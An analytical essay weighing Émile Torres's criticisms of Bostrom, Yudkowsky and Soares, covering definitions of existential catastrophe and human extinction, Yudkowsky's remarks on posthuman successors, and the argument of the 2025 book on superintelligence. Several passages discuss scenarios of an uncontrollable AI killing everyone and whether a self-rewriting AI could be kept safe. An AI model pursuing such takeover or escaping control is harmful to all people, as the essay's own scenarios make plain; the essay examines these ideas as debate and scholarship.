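Torres's dismissal of the canonical sense is also too broad, because that sense covers some outcomes that have little to do with utopia. In 2002 Bostrom included a repressive world government that nobody could ever overthrow, and in 2013 a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. Torres would surely regard both as disasters. Torres could reply that we don't need the concept of existential risk to object to tyranny or misery. That is true, but the complaint is then that the concept is unnecessary,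 and someone who uses it may still be worried about the right things.

### Terminal and final extinction

In the Salon essay, Torres wrote that humanity could go extinct in at least six senses and explained three of them. Terminal extinction is the end of Homo sapiens, and final extinction is the end of Homo sapiens without any successors. In normative extinction, we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

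Torres applied these terms to a well-known example, an AI that kills everyone to turn all available matter into paperclips. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. It would also be normative extinction, because a universe of paperclips contains nothing of value. According to Torres, people in the bundle fear final and normative extinction, but would consider terminal extinction acceptable or even desirable if our successors were good enough.

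The table compares these meanings with Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe.

| Scenario | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential catastrophe, 2013 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone and nothing replaces us | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone and makes paperclips | Yes | No | Yes, because the future has almost no value |
| An AI kills everyone, then builds a happy, conscious civilization | Yes | No | Apparently not |
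| Humans peacefully give way to posthumans with good lives | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone freely chooses to have no children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity survives, but technology stops advancing forever | No | No | Yes |
| A war kills 99% of people and the survivors rebuild | No | No | No |

As a technical term, "existential catastrophe" thus covers more than the public would expect, including some outcomes that humanity survives. "Human extinction" may have a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, because the disappearance of Homo sapiens does not count if suitable successors remain.

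Torres set out the second point more carefully in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), an article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. A superintelligence built on Earth would fit this definition, so if it killed us all, "humanity" would still exist. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for Homo sapiens and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres argues that under their definition too, an AI could wipe out our species without causing human extinction, provided that it had sufficient moral status and counted as our descendant. Two people could therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction while one wanted to preserve our species and the other was working to replace it.

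The article also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction would be bad only for such reasons. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because of the lives, art, science or unfinished projects that would be lost. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most reject any violent means of achieving it.

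Torres explains the difference by imagining a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On all three views, the catastrophe usually gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off, a further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly rises, and a pro-extinctionist thinks it falls. For some longtermists, the rise at the end is far greater than all the badness before it. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be very bad but "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". They thought the worst thing would be that there were no future generations.

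That quotation supports Torres's claim about longtermists' priorities, but not the stronger claim in Salon that people in the bundle do not "ultimately" care whether our species survives, since the quoted work calls the deaths of billions very bad in themselves.

### How well the replies work

If the virus or the paperclip maker killed everyone, it would be an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions, so an obvious reply to Torres is that the public and the experts fear the same thing. The reply fails if an AI kills everyone and goes on to have a good life of its own.

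Bostrom doesn't seem to have had this case in mind. In 2002 he defined "bangs" as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among them. But the machine in his example would survive and turn the solar system into a giant calculator. In 2013 he considered a new intelligent species evolving on Earth after humans died out, and wrote that it would fill the niche of "an extinct humanity", although it too would be intelligent life from Earth. He seems to have meant humans and whatever continues human civilization, which is narrower than his written definition.

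Yet Torres has some support in the text. When Bostrom describes unconscious machines replacing biological minds, he objects to the lack of consciousness, not to the replacement. But even if a massacre by happy machines did not count as an existential catastrophe, Bostrom would not necessarily accept it. He had written in 2002 that disasters outside the category could still be extremely horrible.

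Another reply, from Balwit, is that "potential" refers mainly to people who could have lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan reasoned this way in 1983, long before anyone used the term "existential risk". He calculated that 500 trillion people might live if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth. His reasoning explains why extinction would be a loss without reference to posthumans or space.

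Sagan's argument about extinction doesn't explain why permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, since people would go on living in enormous numbers. Bostrom estimated that humanity on Earth could amount to 10^16 lives, which is a vast future by Sagan's standards but only one part in 10^36 of Bostrom's 2013 estimate for digital people. Balwit said some longtermists would be content with a billion peaceful years on Earth. They have a more modest idea of humanity's potential than Bostrom had in 2013.

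Many writers also use "existential risk" only for extinction. Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion had focused on extinction and ignored his other three classes. The Center for AI Safety used the word "extinction" in its statement, and the public usually encounters existential risk as a risk of extinction. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten "the existence of the human race".

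Even scholars disagree about what these words mean. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers who write about extinction use "humanity" in many ways. Torres explained in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* that their own survey of philosophers mostly assumed terminal extinction. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) concludes that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it. That is a good reason to ask signatories what they meant, and not to assume that they, or Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, meant it in Bostrom's sense. Torres has accused Yudkowsky and Soares of using these words misleadingly.

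### Where the definition changes the verdict

Suppose that every country permanently agrees not to build superintelligence, and that people live long and healthy lives on Earth. Most people would say that humanity had survived, and Torres would have no reason to mourn the digital people who never existed. Whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition depends on how the ban works. If it stops research so early that nobody could ever build a superintelligence, humanity never reaches technological maturity and has stagnated. If people could easily build one but choose not to, they may already be mature under Bostrom's endnote, though he might then ask whether they were wasting most of what they could achieve.

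Torres quotes Bostrom's claim in the 2013 article that "the permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Torres restates this as the view that failing to create a posthuman species would be an enormous moral tragedy. Bostrom's claim is weaker, because he says "may" and is writing about a society that permanently closes off the option, not one that keeps the option but doesn't use it.

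Bostrom's definition does not imply that a permanent ban on superintelligence would be wrong. He writes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, he could call a permanent ban an existential catastrophe and still support it. A temporary ban would not be an existential catastrophe. He describes a delay of several million years as "brief", so the definition gives no reason to oppose a pause that later generations could end.

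A long pause looks worse if we define a desirable future in terms of people now alive. In the 2002 article, Bostrom considered the idea that a good posthuman world would contain as many of us as possible. By that definition, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) had kept most people from dying for good. The 150,000 deaths each day would be part of that disaster. He declined to say whether we should define "desirable" this way.

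The other case where the definition matters is the peaceful replacement of humans by posthumans. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that if humans changed so much that they became a different species, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and might be very desirable. Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. In Salon they cite three people who go further than Bostrom. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that the human race was in its last century. The philosopher Derek Shiller offered a "speculative argument" for engineering our extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks digital life is the desirable next step in evolution, but he is an awkward example for an argument about AI safety because he worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this future.

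Torres's own ethics makes the objection harder to sustain. In the Canadian article they describe themselves as an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications". On an equivalence view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided to have no children, even though our species would end. The same must be true if the last humans die peacefully of old age among posthuman neighbors. Torres and Bostrom would then agree that terminal extinction is not bad in itself.

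Torres can still object in two ways. They say they have some sympathy with a further-loss view they call humanism, which might give our species a value of its own. They also doubt that the replacement would be peaceful, and suggest that posthumans might keep us in pens, as we keep sheep. The second objection is stronger because it concerns what would happen to people and doesn't depend on how "humanity" is defined.

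### "Letter from Utopia"

Torres describes digital posthumans in "surpassing bliss and delight", a phrase from *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008). Bostrom first wrote this short literary piece around 2006 and last revised it in 2020. In it, a posthuman who introduces himself as "one of your possible futures" writes to a living human and urges them to use technology to make life secure, expand the mind and increase wellbeing.

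The letter is good evidence that Bostrom finds a posthuman future attractive and hopes for much more than survival. Its writer compares pleasure to something Utopians sprinkle in their tea. He expects people to move their minds to "more durable media", and some of those he speaks for are artificial persons we might one day create. His plea, "Please, help us come into existence!", is close to the concern for unborn people that Torres rejects.

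But Bostrom's letter describes neither the enormous population nor the settlement of space that Torres attaches to the quotation. It is mainly an appeal to living people about what they or their children could become, so it is poor evidence that Bostrom wants to discard them. The transformation can be gradual, and the writer tells humans to build themselves up "without ever crushing your cores". He also fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people, and advises them to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well.

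The letter doesn't mention existential risk or the danger of AI. The first enemies it names are infection, violence, malnutrition, heart failure and cancer. It then names aging, the target for the reader's "biggest gun". Someone who took this advice literally would be more likely to go into medical research than AI safety.

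## Yudkowsky's remarks on survivors and successors, and the silence of his 2025 book

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described his hopes for posthumans in interviews and online replies, whereas Bostrom put his into a literary letter. Torres quotes four of Yudkowsky's remarks, one in 2023 and three in an October 2025 Truthdig article about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. The article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares hid from their readers a wish to see posthumans replace us. The remarks are Torres's main evidence for that wish because, in Torres's account, Yudkowsky and Soares kept it out of the book.

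### "A chance of reaching the stars someday"

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that governments should agree to stop large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, he wanted the others to destroy it with an air strike. Vice reported that he considered nuclear war preferable to advanced AI, and quoted his demand that governments treat preventing AI extinction as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

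Someone on Twitter then asked Yudkowsky how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI". He answered that there should be enough survivors in close contact "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and a sustainable food supply. In that case there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres quoted the whole reply in Truthdig in 2023 and called it jaw-dropping. Torres took it to mean that Yudkowsky would accept a nuclear war because the survivors could rebuild and settle space, whereas an AI that killed everyone would end that future.

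Yudkowsky deleted the reply because he worried that some people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike. He also explained that in Time he had meant that countries should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and he described his proposal as a horrible last resort. This explanation answers the charge that he advocated a nuclear attack, but it doesn't change the comparison in the deleted reply, where he preferred a war that most people would not survive to an AI that nobody would survive.

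Would he need the stars to reach that preference? It depends on how likely the AI disaster is. Torres cites a study in which about 3 billion people survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. With 8 billion people alive today, such a war would kill 5 billion, or 62.5% of them. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore prefer the war if AI would otherwise kill everyone with a probability above 62.5%. If we also count the 10^14 future people from Greaves and MacAskill's example, and assume that the survivors would rebuild, the war becomes preferable at a probability of only

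5 × 10^9 ÷ 10^14 = 1 in 20,000.

At any probability between those two figures, the choice depends on whether future people count. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions, so he would prefer the war whether or not future people count.

In Time, Yudkowsky proposed risking a war, which is easier to defend than starting one. If an air strike had a 10% chance of causing the war described above, it would kill 500 million people in expectation. Counting only people now alive, the strike would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than 6.25 percentage points. The probabilities are the weak part of the argument, because nobody has a well-tested theory of what a superintelligence would do. A government that trusted a mistaken estimate could cause billions of deaths for nothing.

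The condition Yudkowsky set shows his hopes more clearly. Asked how many people may die, he answered with the smallest population from which humanity could recover. Someone concerned only with people alive today would have no reason to choose that number. They would compare the deaths a policy causes with the deaths it prevents, and would value one more survivor equally above and below the threshold.

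Torres was also alarmed by the change since 2021, when they published their first long essays against longtermism. They recalled in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* that nobody in the movement was then calling for violence or for the sacrifice of living people, and that there were only "provocative ideas buried in the academic literature". By 2023 Yudkowsky was proposing military action in a widely read magazine. But he proposed it to prevent what he regarded as the near-certain death of everyone on Earth, which is very different from sacrificing a billion lives to reduce existential risk by 10^-20, as in Bostrom's example.

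### Beings of light

The remark about beings of light comes from early 2023, when Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions after appearing on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Most of the session was bleak. Yudkowsky compared hoping to solve alignment in time to hoping that a patient's body will suddenly fight off stage four cancer, and he thought humanity was unlikely to have another 30 years. One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, wanted a more hopeful ending, so he asked Yudkowsky to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years, coexisting with a superintelligent AI, and to explain how that had happened.

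According to the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky rejected the word "coexistence", which he thought people had borrowed from the relationship between humans and cows. He predicted that if there was a "glorious transhumanist future", someone had solved alignment, and that if humans were alive at all, the superintelligences were "being quite nice to them".

He then wondered whether it would be ethical to have human children once people could have transhuman ones. He could see the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains, but he compared deliberately having an unenhanced child to having "a very crippled child". He suggested that humans in their present form might be "kind of too sad in some ways". He pictured the happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He said people might be sentimental enough to "clear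 all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. They might also maintain the Sun, which would otherwise swell up or dim, so that the park would last.

Torres quotes most of this in the 2025 article, including the part about letting existing people choose. They leave out the prediction that superintelligences would be nice to any humans still alive, and Yudkowsky's admission that he has friends who disagree with him "so much about this point". The most important omission is at the end, where Torres quotes Yudkowsky's claim that this future was "always the point" for everyone who had been in the field for a long time, but leaves out his next words, "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew."

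Torres then tells readers that Yudkowsky was describing what "everyone in the AI safety camp" had always fought for. Yudkowsky had spoken only of people who had been involved for a long time, and he immediately narrowed even that. Torres removed a limit on who holds the view, as with the missing words "for standard utilitarians". The full remark is still good evidence for the critics, because a founder of the field volunteered that he and his early colleagues had been working for a transhumanist future. His correction makes the testimony more believable.

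The park remark is weaker evidence than it looks in Torres's article. Torres calls it callous and uses it to show that humans would be "ultimately eliminated". Yudkowsky was discussing what to do with the planet. He had just mentioned that people might take the Sun apart, and a park was the sentimental alternative. Nothing in the passage suggests killing anyone, and moments earlier he had allowed that people now alive might choose never to grow old. He doesn't consider that many people might refuse to leave, or who would have the right to move them.

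Yudkowsky's question about children gives Torres more support. If every parent came to share Yudkowsky's doubts, Homo sapiens would survive only as a dwindling number of ageless people who had declined the upgrades. Torres describes this outlook as eugenics. Yudkowsky doesn't propose to stop anyone from having children, but he suggests that having an ordinary child might be wrong, and he insults disabled people in explaining why. Torres objects to the wording, as might a reader with no opinion about AI.

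### A better organism, and a sacrifice

As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not "concerned about being replaced by a better organism" but was "concerned that the organism won't be better". The two men talked for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The remark probably comes from a section of about three minutes near the beginning, listed as "Existential Risk and Species Succession" in the contents of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024).

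One listener wrote in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that Yudkowsky seemed frustrated because he couldn't get Wolfram to agree that "everyone dying is bad". When Yudkowsky predicted that AI would do bad things, Wolfram would ask what "bad" meant. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky complaining toward the end that it was like reporting a forest fire to someone who first wanted to define fire.

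Against such an opponent, it makes sense to grant that one kind of mind might succeed another without disaster, and then to argue that this particular succession would be disastrous. That doesn't make the remark insincere. Torres seems right that Yudkowsky doesn't think terminal extinction, the end of Homo sapiens, would be bad in every case. Torres goes further and says the remark makes it evident that "our species doesn't matter". But a person can value humanity and still think that something better might take its place, just as a person can value their own life without expecting their children to be worse people than they are.

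Yudkowsky went much further in an exchange with Daniel Faggella, whom Torres calls an outright extinctionist. Faggella hosts The Trajectory, a show about what should come after humanity and how to create "a worthy successor". He interviewed Yudkowsky for its episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on enhancing human intelligence as a safer path to AGI. As Torres quotes the exchange, Yudkowsky considered a case in which godlike superintelligences could come about only through "sacrificing all of humanity", and in which the sacrifice would reliably work. If those beings cared about each other and were "still aware of the world and having fun", he said, he would "ultimately make that trade-off".

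Torres also reports Yudkowsky's next point, that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with", but adds that Yudkowsky would "happily" make it. "Happily" is Torres's word. Yudkowsky said "ultimately", which sounds more like someone who has followed an argument to a conclusion he doesn't enjoy. A few paragraphs later, Torres drops the conditions and writes that Yudkowsky would "even sacrifice" all of humanity for this utopia.

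Of all the quotations in the dispute, this one helps the critics most. Bostrom never described Torres's choice between two buttons. Yudkowsky considered a harsher choice, with everyone's lives on one side, and gave his own answer without attributing it to utilitarians or anyone else. Ozy Brennan complains in Asterisk that Torres blurs what people believe with the premises they accept for the sake of a conversation, but this applies only to Yudkowsky's hypothetical premise and not to the preference he stated. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 8 billion people for the sake of beings who don't exist yet, however much fun those beings would have.

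Yudkowsky would accept the sacrifice only if it were reliable and the only way. He believes that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone and leave nothing of value, so by his own account the sacrifice would be useless now. In the good future he described on Bankless, alignment has succeeded and the superintelligences treat people well, so nobody has to die for them. He would therefore oppose today's AI companies as firmly as someone who would never make the trade. A reader may still reasonably hesitate to trust him with a decision in which both conditions seemed to hold.

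### The charge against the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The Spectator reports that they call for an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence, and Soares said in an interview that nations should back the treaty with military force.

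Torres published the article about the book on October 17, 2025. That June they had made part of the argument in Truthdig, in a piece about what Silicon Valley's ideologues mean by "extinction". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The title gives the impression that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The authors really mean that nobody should build it soon.
2. They want it eventually, because they expect a controllable superintelligence to bring immortality, mind-uploading, space colonization and endless pleasure.
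3. Posthumans would enjoy this future, and our species would lose its place in it and disappear.
4. The authors count those posthumans as part of "humanity", so they can warn against human extinction while accepting the end of Homo sapiens.
5. They leave all this out of the book. Readers therefore think the authors want to save our species, when they want to save its chance of producing a successor.

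For the second step, Torres cites a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads. In a footnote, the institute said it would be "tragic" if nobody ever built AI smarter than humans, because so much potential would go to waste. It wanted humanity to build such AI, but "only once we know how to do so safely". Most of the evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from the three interviews.

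The footnote proves that the institute doesn't want a permanent ban, but it doesn't support Torres's claim that the authors want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". Someone who waits until it is safe to build, and thinks that is very far off, is not in a hurry in the ordinary sense. The claim would be accurate only if it meant "as quickly as safety allows", which could take decades or centuries.

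Torres also quotes sentences that reveal more of the authors' views than the charge of concealment suggests. One of them is "humanity should not go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". The word "bleak" would be unnecessary if the authors objected to every possible successor. Another quoted passage calls the alignment problem "possible to solve in principle", so an attentive reader might guess that the authors would build a superintelligence if someone solved it. The authors also openly state the condition that Torres says is missing from the title. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review that appeared a week after the book, reports their claim as one about AI that people create "using current techniques".

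The fourth step is harder to judge. Yudkowsky's remarks to Wolfram and Faggella show that he wouldn't mourn every end of Homo sapiens, but not that he used "extinction" in a special sense in the book. He and Soares warn about the death of everyone on Earth with no worthwhile posthumans to follow, which is human extinction in the ordinary sense as well as in theirs.

### What the authors say outside the book

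In the book's online supplement, which answers questions readers might raise, Yudkowsky and Soares openly state much of what Torres accuses them of hiding. They write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds", which is almost the same thing MIRI said in its footnote. They add that "both of us authors dream of wonderful transhumanist futures".

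Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in the *If Anyone Builds It* piece *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, where an imagined reader suspects them of caring only about humans. They answer that they care about minds of any kind. They write that "humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday", but that it makes an enormous difference whether people rush ahead or first "massively improve our understanding".

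The book does have a grim cosmic side in its ninth chapter, which concludes a story about an AI that destroys humanity. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page in the book's online supplement, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to guess what technology would look like near the physical limits. The chapter's examples include artificial ribosomes, modeled on the structures that make proteins in cells, and ways of using stars for their hydrogen. The book thus shows how much a superintelligence could do with the universe, but readers have to go online to learn what Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see there instead.

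Torres's article doesn't mention the supplement, which makes Torres's word "secrets" hard to defend. The interviews Torres quotes also undercut the word, because people who want to conceal an embarrassing hope don't usually discuss it in public. Yudkowsky spoke about beings of light to a podcast audience that had mostly come to hear about cryptocurrency, and he told the host of a show about successors that he would accept humanity's sacrifice.

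A more modest version of Torres's charge is that the book's silence can give readers a wrong impression. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to persuade as many people as possible, and most people would be less likely to join a campaign if its leaders talked about taking the Sun apart. Leaving such topics for a supplement that few buyers will open is a common kind of tact. Whether it is also a fault depends on whether readers need the missing information to judge what Yudkowsky and Soares ask of them.

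### Does the argument need the hope?

On Bankless, Yudkowsky briefly explained why he thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone. It could gain a small head start in colonizing the universe by using up the energy available on Earth's surface before it left. It would spare us if it cared about us even slightly. But he thinks getting an AI to care a little is about as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a programmer who wants a computer to run Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time still has to write all of Windows 11. He also thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care at all. His argument doesn't depend on people wanting to colonize space.

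Torres is the best evidence that the argument can stand without the hope. In 2023 they dismissed scenarios in which an AI kills everyone, because nobody had plausibly explained how it could. In the October 2025 article they write that they "actually agree" with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, although Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Torres compares this to people destroying ant colonies that are in the way of a new road, without hating the ants. Torres also agrees with the book's main demand, that companies stop trying to build superintelligence, but finds Yudkowsky and Soares's utopia repellent.

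Other readers hope for a posthuman future but reject the book's argument. Ben Goertzel, whose writings helped get cosmism included in the TESCREAL acronym, has spent decades trying to build AGI. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel calls most of the book's thinking misguided, though he welcomes the debate because it touches on fears common in our culture. The Mindplex reviewer expects that people will build superintelligence and that "everything will be fine". Wanting a posthuman future is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for believing that superintelligence would kill us.

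Reviewers with no evident interest in posthumans have also found plenty to discuss in the book. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational program at the University of Texas, complained that it often resorts to fairy tales, parables and science fiction, though the reviewer found these entertaining and mostly plausible on their face. The review also pointed out that the book's claims are very hard to support because superintelligence might never arrive, might take decades, or might work in ways nobody can now foresee. Torres thinks the book is less interesting than what it leaves out, and that all the reviewers missed this. But the reviewers focused on the claims that matter for deciding whether to sign a treaty.

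Torres could answer that the hope still explains why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book. Yudkowsky's history offers a partial test of this. Torres recalls that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky expected his team to build a superintelligence by about 2008 or 2010. In the supplement, Yudkowsky writes that he spent several years trying to bring AI about as quickly as possible, until he recognized that alignment "didn't come free". His estimate of the danger changed, but his hope for a transhumanist future evidently survived. That hope may explain why he took up the subject, but it can't explain why he went from racing to build the technology to campaigning against it.

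Wanting a cosmic future would also be an odd motive for exaggerating the danger. Someone who thinks it would be tragic never to build superintelligence has an incentive to believe that it can be made safe soon, yet Yudkowsky has concluded the opposite, at least about present methods. Torres could object that Yudkowsky fears losing the cosmic future so much that he takes any threat to it too seriously. That criticism would be fair if he put the risk at one in a million and cited the size of the future to justify his concern, but he thinks disaster is nearly certain.

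Yudkowsky objects to this way of arguing in general. When Adams told him that people were dismissing his warnings as the latest doomsday cult, he replied that nobody can find out what AI will do "by psychoanalyzing the people talking about it". They would have to study AI itself, just as they would have to study nuclear weapons to learn whether those could destroy the world. He is right that the danger doesn't depend on anyone's character. But most readers can't check technical claims about superintelligence, so they have to decide whom to trust. Torres opens the article with a list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, including one that nanotechnology would suddenly appear and kill everyone by 2010. That record is relevant to his reliability, probably more so than the kind of utopia he prefers.

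Even the book's publicity was about people alive today. The Spectator highlighted a guess that a person born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school. If the guess is sincere, people have reason to worry even if they don't care about the year 3000. It might be only what the authors think will persuade the public, but it also follows from their stated beliefs.

### Stopping for now or for good

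Torres and the two authors agree about what to do today and disagree about what should happen afterward.

| Question | Torres | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Would an uncontrollable superintelligence kill everyone? | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Should companies stop trying to build one now? | Yes | Yes |
| Could people ever make one safe? | No | Yes, in principle |
| Should anyone ever build one? | No | Yes, once people know how to do it safely |

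Torres supports a permanent ban for two reasons. The first is that nobody could control a superintelligence for long. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. An AI that constantly learns and rewrites its own code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version was as safe as the last.

This argument is strong if the risk of each rewrite stays constant, but weaker if the risk falls quickly. If each rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of going fatally wrong, the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000. A constant risk makes disaster almost certain in the end. But if the first rewrite has a 1% chance of going wrong and each later one is half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk is at most 2%, however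 many rewrites there are. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has proved that the risk can't fall in this way, or shown how to make it fall. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain how, and Torres says they give no convincing reason to think it possible.

The second reason is that success would be as bad as failure. Torres writes that our species will die out whether we build an uncontrollable superintelligence or a controllable one, so "the outcome is the same either way". That is true only if we ignore how the species ends. In one case a machine kills 8 billion people. In the other, as Yudkowsky imagines it, people who want to remain human live on without aging, and the species dwindles because parents choose to have a different kind of child. On Torres's own equivalence view, the first outcome would be far worse than the second. In the Truthdig article, though, Torres asks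 us to value our species "as an end in itself", which suggests that they give their humanist sympathies more weight there than in their academic work. They also expect the posthumans to treat us as a waste of resources, in which case even the peaceful version would turn out badly.

A month later, Torres applied the charge more widely. They argued in an interview with Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a vision in which digital posthumans replace us, and the magazine named Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among its adherents. Musk has founded an AI company, so the charge there is about people building the technology, not people asking governments to stop it.

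For someone deciding whether to support Yudkowsky and Soares, the omitted hope matters most in the treaty's details. A government that wanted a permanent ban would resist any clause that let research resume. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want such a clause, with strict conditions, and might encourage work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence in the meantime. A campaigner who joined them because "humanity could still decide not to build it" should know this before negotiations start, and would learn it from the supplement but probably not from the book.

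## How typical the quoted passages are

Most of the passages that critics quote come from outside the works in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that AI is dangerous, but the hopes expressed in those passages may recur throughout these works too. To find out, a reader has to choose the works before searching them, because critics and defenders could otherwise select works according to whether they mention galaxies.

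### Ten founding works

The ten works below appeared by the end of 2016 and are mainly about AI that could match or outdo people and how to make it safe. Either the critics or people in the field treat them as founding works. The field was still tiny then. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, estimated in its guide *The case for reducing existential risks* that only about 20 people worked full-time on such research.

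These conditions exclude "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2013 article and Beckstead's thesis. The result can't settle the dispute by itself, because a general paper can shape a field even if the field's technical papers never mention it.

The earliest of the ten is by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the fear of losing control back further, to Alan Turing, who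 wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take over.

In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for it. Yudkowsky drafted the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in 2006, and it appeared in a 2008 book on catastrophes.

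In "The Basic AI Drives" (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave in harmful ways. Bostrom wrote three of the ten: "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). The first made the paperclip example famous, although Bostrom describes the paper on his website as "cursory notes". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, sets out practical research problems for people who build machine-learning systems.

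The table counts cosmic passages generously. It includes examples in which a machine, not humanity, spreads through space, although critics seldom quote these.

| Work | Cosmic passages and where they stand | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | None in the argument for an intelligence explosion | Nothing |
| Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | Throughout, on superhuman successors | Describe a future that is part hope and part threat |
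| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | An example of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer; an interlude on life under a benevolent superintelligence | Support the danger; describe a hoped-for future |
| Bostrom, "Ethical Issues", 2003 | The paperclip example; a list of technologies that includes interstellar probes | Support the danger; describe a hoped-for future |
| Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 | Examples of machines that cover the solar system with useless objects; a statement of values in the fourth part | Support the danger; raise the stakes; describe a hoped-for future |
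| Yudkowsky, "Positive and Negative Factor", drafted 2006 | An example of a galaxy covered in tiny smiling faces; Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe | Support the danger; define a term |
| Omohundro, 2007 | None in the argument for the drives | Nothing |
| Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will", 2012 | The discussion of why an AI would gather resources | Support the danger |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The box on the cosmic endowment; the chapters on an AI's goals; the last page | All four |
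| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None | Nothing |

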